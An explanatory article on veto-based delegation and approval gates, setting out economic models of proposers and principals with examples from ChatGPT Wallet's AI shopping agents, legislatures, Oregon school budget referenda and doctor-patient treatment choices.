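# Veto-based delegation and approval gates: when an agent proposes and the principal may only accept or refuse

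## The arrangement: the agent proposes, the principal accepts or refuses

Veto-based delegation divides a decision between two parties, one of whom knows more than the other. The better-informed party, whom economists call the agent, proposes an action. The principal, whose interests the decision should serve, may accept or refuse the proposal but cannot substitute an action of her own. If she refuses, a default takes effect. The term comes from work on legislatures, where a committee drafts a bill and the full chamber passes or rejects it. Companies that sell AI agents now use the same structure when they make an agent wait for a person's approval before it does something consequential.

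For example, on 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called dots, buy things for their users. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), a user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.

Suppose a user asks her dot for a new laptop and the dot comes back with one model at one price. The dot is the agent, the user is the principal, and the proposal is that laptop at that price. The default is no purchase, which leaves her with her money and her old machine. The state is the fact that determines which laptop would be best for her. Here it is how powerful a machine her work needs, which the dot has worked out and she has not. The bias, written b, is the distance between the laptop the dot would choose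 and the one she would choose if she knew everything the dot knows. The term implies nothing about motives. Constantin notes that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, which removes the most obvious reason for a dot to favour more expensive goods. But a dot that learned about laptops mostly from enthusiasts' reviews could also favour more expensive models.

### Four ways to divide a decision

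Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, classifies these arrangements by what the principal may do after overruling the agent. If she may do anything, the arrangement is pure advice, and she takes whatever action looks best to her after hearing the proposal. If she has given up the power to overrule, it is full delegation. In veto-based delegation, she may overrule the agent only in favor of a single default action that everyone knows beforehand. In the laptop case, the product that OpenAI launched uses veto-based delegation. A dot that reports its findings and leaves the shopping to the user gives pure advice, while one that buys with her card and tells her afterwards has full delegation.

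Constrained delegation does not fit on that scale, because the principal makes a promise before the agent acts. She announces a set of permitted actions, called the delegation set, and the agent may choose any action in it. OpenAI expects its wallet to move toward this arrangement. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as saying that users would "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters", which could be spending limits, purchase categories or time periods.

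A veto differs from a spending limit in that the principal decides after seeing the agent's choice. Suppose the user has allowed anything up to $1,500 and her dot picks a laptop at $1,490. If she knows that the dot leans towards expensive machines, she can infer from its choice that something a little cheaper would have suited her better. Under the limit, she has already promised to let the purchase through. A veto would let her act on her inference, but only by going without a laptop. Mylovanov shows that the lack of a promise need not leave her worse off if she can choose the default well and the agent's bias always points the same way, but many principals have to accept an existing default.

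### The model

Most of the theory uses one small model, which Mylovanov takes over from earlier work on advice. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The action is also a number. The principal's ideal action equals the state, and the agent's ideal action equals the state plus b, with b above zero. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and that party's ideal. With ω for the state and p for the action:

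- the principal's loss is (p − ω)²
- the agent's loss is (p − ω − b)²

For the laptop, 0 is the most basic machine on sale and 1 is the most powerful. If the state is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the user would be best off with a machine at 0.3, but the dot would pick one at 0.4. A user who knew nothing would choose 0.5, the middle of the range. Because misses are squared, a miss of 0.2 counts four times as much as a miss of 0.1, so both parties dislike unpredictable outcomes as well as wrong ones.

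The model compares laptops only on power, but real laptops also differ in weight, screen and battery. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, calls the version with a single dimension "quite special". The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what the principal would want in each state. In another branch of the literature, which includes *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), the party with the veto has the private information, and the proposer has to guess what she will accept. When a user has never told her dot how much she minds spending, both she and the dot have private information.

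Economists predict behaviour in such a model by looking for an equilibrium, which is a way of proposing and a way of responding such that neither party could do better by changing only its own. The agent makes the proposal that serves it best given how the principal responds, and the principal chooses the response that serves her best given what she believes about the state. Her beliefs must match the agent's actual behaviour. For example, if the agent makes a certain proposal only in states above 0.6, she must conclude from that proposal that the state is above 0.6.

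That last requirement doesn't determine what the principal should believe when the agent makes a proposal she never expected to see. She can't interpret the proposal from the agent's usual behaviour, so almost any belief is consistent with the theory. She might take the surprise as a sign that the default would have been ideal, and refuse. Different beliefs about surprises support different equilibria, and Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, find substantially more equilibria under a veto than under pure advice. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about which equilibrium to expect.

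### Why a biased adviser is vague

Pure advice is a natural setting for studying how bias affects communication. Sending a message has no direct effect on the agent's payoff and commits nobody to anything, so economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) worked out what they can convey.

If the user believed every report exactly, the dot would not report honestly. In state 0.3 it would report 0.4, because that gets it the machine it favours. A user who understood this would subtract 0.1 from every report, and the dot would then do better by adding 0.2. No amount of discounting solves this, because the dot can always inflate its report a little more.

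Vague reports can remain credible. Suppose the dot can send only two messages, "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. A user who hears "low" picks 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, and a user who hears "high" picks 0.65. In state 0.3 the dot would like 0.4, which is exactly 0.25 away from both, so it does not care which message it sends. In any lower state it prefers the outcome of "low", and in any higher state the outcome of "high", so neither the dot nor the user has a reason to deviate. The dot still favours more powerful machines than the user does, but if it exaggerated in state 0.2, where it wants 0.3, it would get 0.65, which is further from what it wants than the 0.15 it gets by sending "low".

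The agent at each border is indifferent, so it must be equally far from the actions on either side. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one before it, as Wolitzky derives. When b is 0.1, the second interval is 0.4 longer than the first, so their lengths are 0.3 and 0.7. A third message is impossible because the second and third intervals would exceed the first by 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole range. Once b reaches 0.25, even two messages are impossible, and the agent can tell the principal nothing that she should believe.

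Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium of their more general model takes this form, with the agent in effect revealing only which interval contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.) Equilibria take this form because the actions must be a minimum distance apart. Any two neighbouring actions that the agent's messages can bring about are separated by a border state, where the agent's ideal is halfway between the two actions and the principal's ideal is lower by b. The lower action cannot be above the principal's ideal at the border, because she takes it only when the state is below the border. The lower action is therefore at least b below the halfway point and the higher one at least b above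 it, so the two are at least 2b apart, and only finitely many actions fit between 0 and 1. A smaller bias leaves room for more of them, and if the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium, the principal does better as their preferences come closer.

However small the bias, there is always also an equilibrium in which the agent's messages mean nothing and the principal ignores them. The argument also applies only if the state varies smoothly. If there were only four kinds of laptop, at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, an agent with a small enough bias would report honestly, because even the smallest lie would move the outcome further from its ideal. With a bias of 3/16, as in Wolitzky's example, the agent would lie in the lowest state, because honesty would leave the outcome 3/16 from its ideal and claiming the next state up would leave it only 1/16 away.

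Under a veto, a proposal gives the principal some information about the state and is also the action she will get if she accepts. Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe two distortions that result. Under pure advice, communication is noisy, though the actions are on average what the principal wants. Full delegation uses all the agent's information, but every action is higher than the principal wants. The veto equilibria that economists have identified show some of both distortions.

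### Where the arrangement occurs

In a legislature, this arrangement is called the closed rule. A committee that has studied a subject reports a bill, and the full chamber must pass it without amendments or reject it. Lubensky and Schmidbauer point out that voters face the same choice over a municipal bond, because they can reject the borrowing but cannot write in a smaller sum. Their other main example is a patient, who may refuse the treatment a doctor recommends but may not prescribe herself a different one. A doctor who earns more from more treatment is biased in the model's sense.

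The board of an American public corporation is an agent to the shareholders and a principal to the managers, with a veto at each level. Mylovanov notes that shareholders must approve the board's proposals on new directors, the choice of auditor, mergers and new issues of stock. The board in turn ratifies the managers' major policy initiatives and their decisions on senior hiring and pay.

During the Great Depression, the United States Congress began to hand decisions to executive agencies while keeping a right to disapprove them, known as the legislative veto. The Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. Justice White, dissenting, thought that Congress would now have to choose between the "hopeless task of writing laws with the requisite specificity" and abdicating to the executive branch. In the terms above, he feared that without a veto only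 constrained delegation and full delegation would remain, and that the constraints would be impossible to write. Congress found other ways to keep a veto. For example, a 2006 appropriations act set aside $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors, but withheld $160 million of it until the appropriations committees approved a spending plan.

Mylovanov identifies the features these cases share. The agent knows more than the principal and is responsible for making proposals. The principal can refuse a proposal, but she lacks the right, the expertise or the time to draw up an alternative. The agent's pay does not depend on what the agent proposes, so the principal cannot use a bonus or a fine to correct the agent's bias.

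### Amending, stopping and staying silent

A principal who can amend has more than a veto. If the chamber may freely rewrite the committee's bill, members will use the draft to learn about the facts and then pass whatever they prefer, so the committee only advises. Small powers of amendment are common in practice. In ChatGPT Wallet, by Steele's account, the user selects which card to charge. She can presumably also refuse and tell the dot to look again. This changes the default, because a refusal then leads to a second proposal from a dot that has learned something about her.

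The power to stop an action already under way differs from the power to refuse a proposal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product since withdrawn, describes an agent that paused for confirmation when needed and that the user could also interrupt mid-task. Refusing a proposed booking leaves the user where she was, but if she stops an agent halfway through changing her flights, she may have lost the old ticket without yet having the new one. In effect, her default is whatever the agent has done so far, and she may not know what that is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes "in-the-loop approval checkpoints" from "on-the-loop monitoring" and recommends that whoever deploys an agent match the form of oversight to the action's risk and reversibility.

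In some arrangements, the principal's silence counts as consent. The British parliament has two procedures for regulations that ministers make under powers it has given them. Under the affirmative procedure, a regulation needs parliament's explicit approval. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law unless parliament disapproves it within 40 days. Mylovanov counts both as veto-based delegation, which is reasonable in his model because the principal reads every proposal and always answers, so both procedures lead to the same result. The results differ when the principal is too busy to answer, because a regulation she ignores fails under the affirmative procedure but passes under the negative one. The American legislative veto, as a power to disapprove, was closer to the negative procedure. ChatGPT Wallet works like the affirmative procedure, so a user who never looks at the request buys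 nothing.

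## How much power the right to propose carries

An agent can have power over the principal even when she knows everything he knows. She can only choose between his proposal and the default, so he can ask for a great deal as long as the default is slightly worse for her than what he proposes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much he can ask for in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their agent is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget he can get and must put it to the voters. If they reject it, the district can spend only what the law allows without a vote.

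### The acceptance set

Put the possible actions on a line from 0 to 100. Suppose the principal's ideal is 50, the agent's ideal is 100, and both of them know this. If the default is 20, a refusal leaves the principal 30 away from her ideal. She will therefore accept any proposal that is no more than 30 away, which means anything from 20 to 80. The agent proposes 80, because it is the point in that range nearest to his own ideal. (At exactly 80 she is indifferent. Economists usually assume that she accepts, since he could always offer 79 instead.)

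The same reasoning works for any default d and any ideal x of the principal. Her acceptance set lies between d and 2x − d, the point on the other side of x that is equally far from it.

| Default | Principal accepts | Agent proposes | Principal's distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | only 50 | 50 | 0 |
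| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 (no change) | 20 |

For each point the default falls below 50, the outcome moves one point towards the agent's ideal, reaching it when the default is 0. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat". The principal gains nothing from any of these proposals. With a default of 20, for instance, the agent proposes 80, which is 30 away from her ideal, the same distance as the default. If she could amend, she would change every proposal to 50.

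She does gain when the agent wants less than the most she would accept. If the default is 20 and the agent's ideal is 70, the agent proposes 70, and she ends up 20 away from her ideal instead of 30. If the default is 70 and the agent wants 100, no proposal is better for both of them, so the default stands.

In a referendum, a majority of voters acts as the principal. Each voter has an acceptance set, and the agent proposes the largest budget that lies in at least half of these sets. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if the superintendent can impose some taxes without their approval, a result they called "seemingly perverse". In the example above, a default of 0 lets him get 100. If he could spend 40 without a vote, the default would be 40, and the voters would approve at most 60.

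Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will approve for the new one, although the old bridge's condition does not affect the best size for its replacement. They also warned against bills then before Congress that would have made federal agencies justify their budgets from zero every five years. The sponsors wanted to cut waste, but a default of zero makes an agency stronger if it controls the proposal and Congress wants its work to continue.

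An agent who knows the acceptance set never proposes anything outside it, so the principal never refuses. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, conclude that nobody can judge a veto's strength from how often its holder uses it. With a default of 40, the agent in the table gives up 40 of the 100 he would like, even though the principal never refuses a proposal.

### Evidence from school budgets

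Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test their model in Oregon. A school district there could levy a certain amount each year without a vote and needed the voters' approval for anything more. State law based that amount on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6 percent a year. School officials in the 1970s therefore had no control over it, and it varied widely between districts and was zero in many. If districts spent what the median voter wanted, this amount would not affect their spending.

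Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed the budget elections that 111 Oregon school districts held in 1971, in which the first proposals averaged $957 per student. They estimated that a default budget below about $211 per student was too low to keep the schools open. Districts with defaults just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income, the local cost of taxes and the number of children per family. The threat of closure was real, because failed votes had closed the schools in some districts for several months.

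The default that mattered was the one voters believed they faced. Districts received state aid averaging $229 per student however the vote went, yet voters behaved as if the aid did not exist. If they had taken it into account, nearly every district's default would have been above the threshold. Part of the superintendents' power therefore came from knowing something that the voters did not.

Districts that spent little in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways the estimates miss. A later change in the law avoids some of this problem because it moved the default across the whole state. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon gave its districts a "safety net", under which a district that lost a vote could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared this period with the earlier one, when the default was often zero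 or very low, and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat.

Some officials don't try to get the largest budget possible. In a study of 544 school districts in New York state for the 1975–76 school year, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like the agent in the model, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. In Oregon between 1981 and 1986, large districts relied on low defaults and the implied threat of closures to get more spending than the voters wanted, according to *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*. In the model's terms, officials in small districts seem to have had a smaller bias, and an agent gains little from the right to propose when it wants what the principal wants.

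In the Oregon elections, 42 of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied lost their first vote. This does not fit the model, because officials who knew what the voters would accept would have lost none.

### When the agent doesn't know what she will accept

Suppose only the principal knows her ideal. The agent's ideal is still 100, and the default is 0. Cameron and McCarty give an example in which her ideal is either 25 or 60. If it is 25, she accepts nothing above 50. If it is 60, she accepts 100, because 100 is 40 away from her ideal and the default is 60 away.

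The agent can propose 50, which she will certainly accept but which is 50 short of his ideal. Or he can propose 100, which she will accept if her ideal is 60 but refuse if it is 25, leaving him with nothing. If he wants to minimize his average distance from 100, he proposes 100 whenever the chance that her ideal is 25 is below one half. Refusals in this model happen when that gamble fails. They become more likely as the expected distance between the two parties' ideals grows, because the safe proposal then leaves the agent further from his ideal.

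The principal might tell the agent something before he proposes, as American presidents do when they threaten to veto a bill. Matthews's *Veto Threats* (1989) treats such threats as cheap talk. As Cameron and McCarty explain, the principal can't credibly reveal her exact ideal. An agent who believed her would propose the mirror image of the default on the other side of her ideal, which is no better for her than a refusal. She would therefore do better to claim an ideal closer to the default than her real one.

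A cruder message can be credible. Suppose the example has a third possibility, that the principal's ideal is 100, the same as the agent's. The chances are 40 percent for an ideal of 25, 20 percent for 60 and 40 percent for 100. If the principal says nothing, the agent proposes 100, and she refuses 40 percent of the time. Now suppose she can either threaten a veto or say she is happy to cooperate. If her ideal is 100, she cooperates, since a threat would only get her a proposal she likes less. Otherwise she threatens. After a threat, there is a two-in-three chance that her ideal is 25, so the agent lowers the proposal to 50, which she accepts.

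Both sides can benefit from this. The agent ends up 30 from his ideal on average, compared with 40 when the principal says nothing. A principal whose ideal is 60 gets an action 10 away from it instead of 40 away. She is bluffing, because she would have accepted 100. However, Matthews also considered principals whose ideals can lie anywhere in a range, and some of those who threaten still reject the softer proposal. As with any cheap talk, the agent may also ignore what the principal says.

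### Offering a menu

The agent could instead offer several actions and let the principal pick one or refuse them all, as a salesperson does when he brings out three laptops. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* shows that a menu is usually better for the agent than a single proposal.

Suppose he was going to propose 40, and offers every action from 40 to 100 instead. What happens depends on the principal's ideal:

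- If it is below 20, she refuses, because the default of 0 is closer to it than 40 is.
- If it is between 20 and 40, she takes 40.
- If it is between 40 and 100, she takes exactly her ideal.
- If it is above 100, she takes 100.

A principal with an ideal below 40 does the same as if the agent had proposed 40 alone. A principal with a higher ideal now chooses an action above 40, which the agent prefers. The menu is therefore better for the agent than the single proposal if there is any chance that her ideal is above 40. The same argument applies to any proposal made alone except 100, because there is nothing higher to add. Proposing only 100 can be the agent's best choice, for instance if he cares only about the average action and higher ideals are more likely than lower ones. But it is never his best choice if his loss is the squared distance from his ideal, because a small concession near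 his ideal then adds almost nothing to his loss and noticeably lowers the chance of a refusal.

Adding lower actions to the menu wins over some principals who would have refused, but it also lets others choose a lower action than they would have otherwise. If higher ideals are no more likely than lower ones, the agent should offer everything down to the default. If the agent removed the actions between 40 and 60 from that full menu, a principal whose ideal is between 40 and 50 would drop to 40, and one whose ideal is between 50 and 60 would move up to 60. When the first case is at least as likely as the second, the agent gains nothing on average and makes the outcome less predictable.

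The table below quantifies this on a line rescaled so that the default is 0 and the agent's ideal is 1. It assumes that the principal's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere in between, and that each party's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal.

| What the agent does | Agent's average loss | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows her ideal and makes one proposal | 0.167 | 0.083 |
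| Doesn't know it and offers everything from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Doesn't know it and makes the best single proposal, 2/3 | 0.407 | 0.037 |

The agent's ignorance hurts him a lot and helps the principal. When he offers the menu, she always gets her ideal outcome, so his right to propose no longer hurts her. When he makes a single proposal, she refuses it a third of the time, which is bad for both of them.

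A menu can also leave both the agent and the principal better off than a veto threat. After a threat, the agent has to make one softer proposal, the same one for every principal who threatened. When he lowers the bottom of a menu, a principal who wants more still chooses more, so the agent loses less by conceding and concedes more. Under the paper's conditions, no principal is worse off with the menu that is best for the agent than with a threat, whatever her ideal, and some are better off.

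The theory predicts that the agent offers the principal a smaller menu when her likely ideals are closer to his. He includes lower actions only to avoid a refusal, and a principal who probably agrees with him is unlikely to refuse. At the extreme, an agent who is almost certain that her ideal is 45 on the scale from 0 to 100 offers almost nothing below 90. Similarly, a salesperson on commission would show wealthier customers fewer products, all of them at the top of the range.

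Economists usually find the opposite when someone delegates to an expert. A manager gives more freedom to a subordinate who shares her aims, because he will use his knowledge in ways she would approve of. Here the principal's knowledge is useful to the agent only for learning what she will accept. The prediction requires a strong definition of "closer", in which every higher ideal becomes more likely relative to every lower one. Under weaker definitions, the menu can grow.

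The paper's political example is a dispute over the war in Iraq. In 2007, Congress passed a funding bill that set a deadline of April 2008 for American troops to leave. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress did not have the votes to override him. The bill that became law replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress. This fits the theory, since Congress gave more discretion to a president who disagreed with it. However, Congress may also have valued the executive's expertise, and one case isn't enough to separate the two motives.

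### Proposing again after a refusal

Legislatures, school boards and AI agents can all propose again when a principal refuses. If both sides know each other's preferences, the chance to hold out for a better proposal does not help the principal. In the first example, the default is 20 and the principal's ideal is 50. In the last round the agent will propose 80, which is no better for her than the default. In the round before, she has nothing to gain by waiting, so she accepts 80 then, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Cameron and McCarty credit this result to Primo, who showed in 2002 that it also holds when there is no last round.

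Holding out becomes worthwhile when the agent is unsure of the principal's ideal, because a refusal may convince him that she is hard to please. In the earlier example, her ideal is either 25 or 60 and the default is 0. Suppose the agent plans to propose 100 first and 50 if she refuses, but a refusal may end the talks and leave the default in place. A principal whose ideal is 60 can accept 100 and be 40 away. If she refuses, she will be 10 away if he comes back with 50 and 60 away if the talks collapse. Accepting is better only if the chance of collapse is at least 60 percent. If it is lower, she refuses 100, even though she prefers it to the default, so that the agent will think her ideal is 25.

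When the parties are patient and talks never collapse, this seems to leave the agent very weak. A seller who can't commit to holding his price has the same problem. Customers who expect a cut wait for it, so he ends up charging what the least eager customer would pay. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) shows that an agent facing a veto can escape this problem through a strategy called leapfrogging.

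Suppose the principal's ideal is either 40 or 60, and the agent doesn't know which. The default is still 0 and the agent's ideal is 100. A principal whose ideal is 40 will accept at most 80. One whose ideal is 60 would accept 100 but would much prefer 80. An agent who opens with 100 therefore faces the seller's problem. If only a principal with an ideal of 60 accepted that offer, he would learn from a refusal that her ideal was 40, and he would propose 80 next. A patient principal with an ideal of 60 therefore refuses and waits, so the agent gets about 80 whichever ideal she has.

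Suppose he opens with a proposal just below 20 instead. A principal at 40 accepts, because it is about 20 from her ideal and the default is 40 away. A principal at 60 refuses. She expects a proposal of 100 next, and 100 is as close to her ideal as 20 is. Her refusal tells the agent that her ideal is 60, so he proposes 100 and sticks to it. He has no reason to soften, because the only principal who could still be bargaining with him will accept 100. If there is an 80 percent chance that her ideal is 60, the average outcome is about 84, compared with 80 when he makes concessions. (If he is surer than that, he may open with 100 and leapfrog only later.)

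A seller can't leapfrog, because every customer prefers a lower price and nobody would turn one down to wait for a higher one. Leapfrogging works here because a principal can find a proposal too low as well as too high. Ali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a patient agent can do almost as well by leapfrogging as by committing to the best possible menu.

But the same situations often also have equilibria in which refusals force concessions, and the theory does not predict which kind will occur. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to norms. Under a norm of concessions, an agent can even be worse off than if he could make only one proposal.

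Leapfrogging also depends on an acceptance being final. If the agent could treat an accepted 20 as the new default and propose again, he would believe that the principal's ideal is 40 and propose 60, which is as far from 40 as 20 is. A principal whose ideal is 60 would anticipate this and also accept 20, since she would soon get her ideal. The agent could then no longer identify her by her refusal. Ali and colleagues leave this case open. It matters for legislation, where an enacted bill normally becomes the default for the next one.

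Officials in the Oregon elections barely lowered their proposals after a refusal. The model in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had predicted that an official who can hold several votes and is unsure who will turn out would start high and come down. Of the 42 districts that lost their first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three proposed slightly more, and only 10 cut it by more than 2 percent. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973 per student. Yet 25 of these districts won the second vote, 13 the third and four the fourth.

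Ladha and colleagues suspect that the electorate changed. As school closures approached, people who wanted the budget to pass had more reason to vote. They cite a Michigan district where a budget failed, then passed unchanged after more women with school-age children turned out. With only 42 districts, they could not rule out that officials learned from their defeats. The elections also provide little evidence about leapfrogging, because it requires a principal who thinks ahead about what her refusal will reveal, and a crowd of voters is unlikely to do that.

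### Changing what the principal wants

An agent who can propose can usually also argue for his proposal. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) consider an interest group that drafts a bill and then lobbies a legislator to pass it. Neither knows which policy would suit the legislator best, but the group can commission a study. The group decides what the study will measure but can't hide or alter the result.

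A principal who is unsure of her ideal θ and has squared losses accepts a proposal p if its expected loss is no greater than the default's. With the default at 0, this means E[(p − θ)²] ≤ E[θ²], which simplifies to p ≤ 2E[θ]. This is the mirror-image rule with her expected ideal, E[θ], in place of a known one.

Suppose the principal's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100, and the agent's is 100. Her expected ideal is 0, so without a study she rejects every proposal above the default. If the agent commissions a study that reports only whether her ideal is above or below −33, one time in three it is below, and the default stands. The other two times in three, her expected ideal rises to 33, and she accepts a proposal of 67.

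A proposal of 67 is as far from the principal's new expected ideal as the default is, on the opposite side, so on average accepting it is as bad for her as refusing. The agent has used the study to widen the range of proposals she will accept and has taken all of the gain, leaving her no better off for having learned something about her own interests.

The agent benefits from keeping the study vague, because the report "above −33" covers both principals who want a large change and principals whose ideal is slightly below 0, who would reject any proposal above 0 if they knew their ideal. On the scale where the agent's ideal is 1, his average loss is 1 without a study, 0.41 with this one, and 0.58 with a study that reveals the principal's exact ideal to both of them. If his loss is also squared distance, −33 is the best cutoff for him.

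Kim and colleagues prove that the agent never needs a study with more than two possible results and sometimes should commission no study. If the principal's ideal is certain to be on his side of the default, a study can raise her expected ideal only by risking an equal fall, and he prefers the safe outcome. Persuasion is worth most to him when she probably disagrees with him, which is when the right to propose is worth little on its own. These results assume that he does not know the state either, since an agent who knew it would reveal something about it by what he chose to propose.

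## What a proposal reveals when the agent knows more

When only the agent knows the state, the principal has to judge a proposal partly by why the agent made it. A patient whose doctor recommends surgery can infer that she is quite ill. But the doctor knows that she will draw conclusions from his recommendation, and that she will refuse if she thinks he is recommending more treatment than she needs, so he may consider her beliefs when deciding what to recommend.

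Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and the default is 0 in the standard model. The principal then accepts any proposal up to twice the state she expects, by the mirror-image rule.

### Why the agent cannot always propose his ideal

Suppose the agent proposed his own ideal in every state. The principal could then subtract 0.1 from each proposal and know the state exactly. If he proposed 0.6, she would infer a state of 0.5 and accept, since 0.6 is only 0.1 too high and the default is 0.5 too low. She would refuse any proposal below 0.2 because the default would be closer to what she wants. For example, a proposal of 0.15 would imply a state of 0.05, so the proposal would be 0.1 too high and the default only 0.05 too low.

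In state 0.05 the agent would therefore propose 0.2 instead of 0.15. The principal would think the state was 0.1 and accept, leaving him 0.05 from his ideal instead of 0.15. He would do the same in every other state below 0.1. But then a proposal of 0.2 would usually mean a state of about 0.05, so she would refuse it too.

Honest proposals therefore fail in low states, where the principal might prefer the default. The agent has to make the same proposal in several states, so she loses information. In high states the default is so bad for her that she accepts the agent's ideal action even though she knows it is too high. A veto thus produces both distortions, vague proposals and actions biased towards the agent.

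### Building an equilibrium

Lubensky and Schmidbauer show how to construct every equilibrium of this model by dividing the states into intervals. Within an interval, either the agent makes one proposal for all the states (they pool) or he proposes his ideal in each state (they separate). When the default is lower than anything the agent would want, as it is here, the construction starts at state 0 and works upwards:

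1. Choose the action for the lowest interval. This interval has to pool, because the principal would refuse an agent who revealed that the state was 0. The action can be anything from 0 to 0.2. In state 0 the agent wants 0.1, so he would rather have the default than anything above 0.2.
2. Choose where the interval ends. It must include enough high states that the principal is willing to accept the action.
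3. Find the next action. At the border between two intervals, the agent must be equally happy with the actions on either side. If the lower action falls short of his ideal there, the next one must exceed it by the same amount, and the next interval pools as well. If he already gets his ideal at the border, the next interval can separate.
4. Choose where that interval ends, under the same conditions, and continue until the intervals reach 1.

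The first action is 0.1, the agent's ideal in state 0. The principal accepts 0.1 only if she expects a state of at least 0.05, so the first interval must reach at least 0.1. If it ends there, the agent's ideal at the border is 0.2. He must be indifferent there between 0.1 and the next action, so the next action must be 0.3. The principal accepts 0.3 only if she expects a state of at least 0.15, so the second interval must run from 0.1 to at least 0.2. If it ends at 0.2, the agent's ideal at that border is 0.3, and he can propose his ideal in that state and above.

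| State | Agent proposes | State she expects | Her average loss in these states | Contribution to her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0233 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 to 1 | the state plus 0.1 | the true state | 0.0100 | 0.0080 |

Neither party can do better. The actions available to the agent are 0 (if he provokes a refusal), 0.1, and any action of 0.3 or more, and in every state he proposes the one nearest to his ideal. In state 0.04, for instance, his ideal is 0.14, so he proposes 0.1. In state 0.17, his ideal is 0.27, so he proposes 0.3.

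The principal is indifferent between the default and a proposal of 0.1 or 0.3, since each is twice the state she expects when she sees it. She strictly prefers every proposal above 0.3 to the default. She must refuse proposals between 0.1 and 0.3, which she never expects to see. She will refuse 0.2, for example, if she thinks it comes from states averaging less than 0.1, which is a natural belief because 0.1 comes from states averaging 0.05 and 0.3 from states averaging 0.15.

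Her expected loss is the average squared gap between the action and the state. In the first interval, the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1, so its average square is 0.1³ / (3 × 0.1), or 0.0033. In the second, it is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, so its average square is (0.2³ − 0.1³) / (3 × 0.1), or 0.0233. Above 0.2, the gap is always 0.1, so its square is 0.01. Weighting these values by the lengths of the intervals gives an expected loss of 0.0107.

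Her expected loss also equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap. The average gap is b, so the tilt towards the agent adds b², or 0.01, to her loss. The variance is 2b³/3, or 0.0007, and is her loss from the vagueness of the proposals. The agent bears this second loss too, so both would gain if he could communicate more precisely without changing the average action.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer consider a doctor and patient who may disagree because he earns more from more treatment and she pays part of the bill. Suppose he wants 0.05 more treatment than is medically best and she wants 0.05 less. In the most informative equilibrium, she gets no treatment if the illness is below 0.05, a treatment of 0.2 if it is between 0.05 and 0.25, and 0.4 if it is between 0.25 and 0.35. The doctor can tailor the treatment only to illnesses above 0.35. If the illness is 0.23, for example,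 he would like to prescribe 0.28 but prescribes 0.2 because she would refuse 0.28.

If insurance covers more of a patient's bill, she wants nearly what her doctor wants, and his recommendations become more precise. The average amount of treatment barely changes here, because she can only accept or refuse what he offers, although economists often expect insured patients to consume more.

### Other equilibria

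Under pure advice, once the first border is fixed, the others follow, because the principal always takes the action that is best on average for the interval. Under a veto she only has to prefer the proposal to the default, so each interval can end in many places. With the same bias of 0.1 and default of 0, the construction also produces these equilibria:

- The agent proposes 0.2 in all states below 0.2, then 0.4 up to state 0.3, and his ideal above that. Her expected loss is 0.0120.
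- The principal refuses every change, so the agent never bothers to propose one. Her expected loss is 0.3333.
- The agent makes the same proposals as in the table up to state 0.8, but proposes 0.9 in every higher state. Her expected loss is 0.0093.

In the last of these equilibria, the principal learns less than in the worked example but does better. The agent would like up to 1.1 in the highest states, and 0.9 is what she would want there on average. Lubensky and Schmidbauer use a similar equilibrium, with a default in the middle of the range, to show that the most informative equilibrium need not be the principal's best. But the one here depends on an odd threat to refuse 0.95 while accepting 0.9, even though refusing leaves her with nothing. She would do that only if she believed that the slightly larger request came from a state below 0.475.

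Economists usually expect the parties to play the most informative equilibrium, which is the one in the table, but the model doesn't require this. Different choices of equilibrium have led to opposite conclusions about whether legislatures should restrict amendments.

### Why a legislature might give up the right to amend

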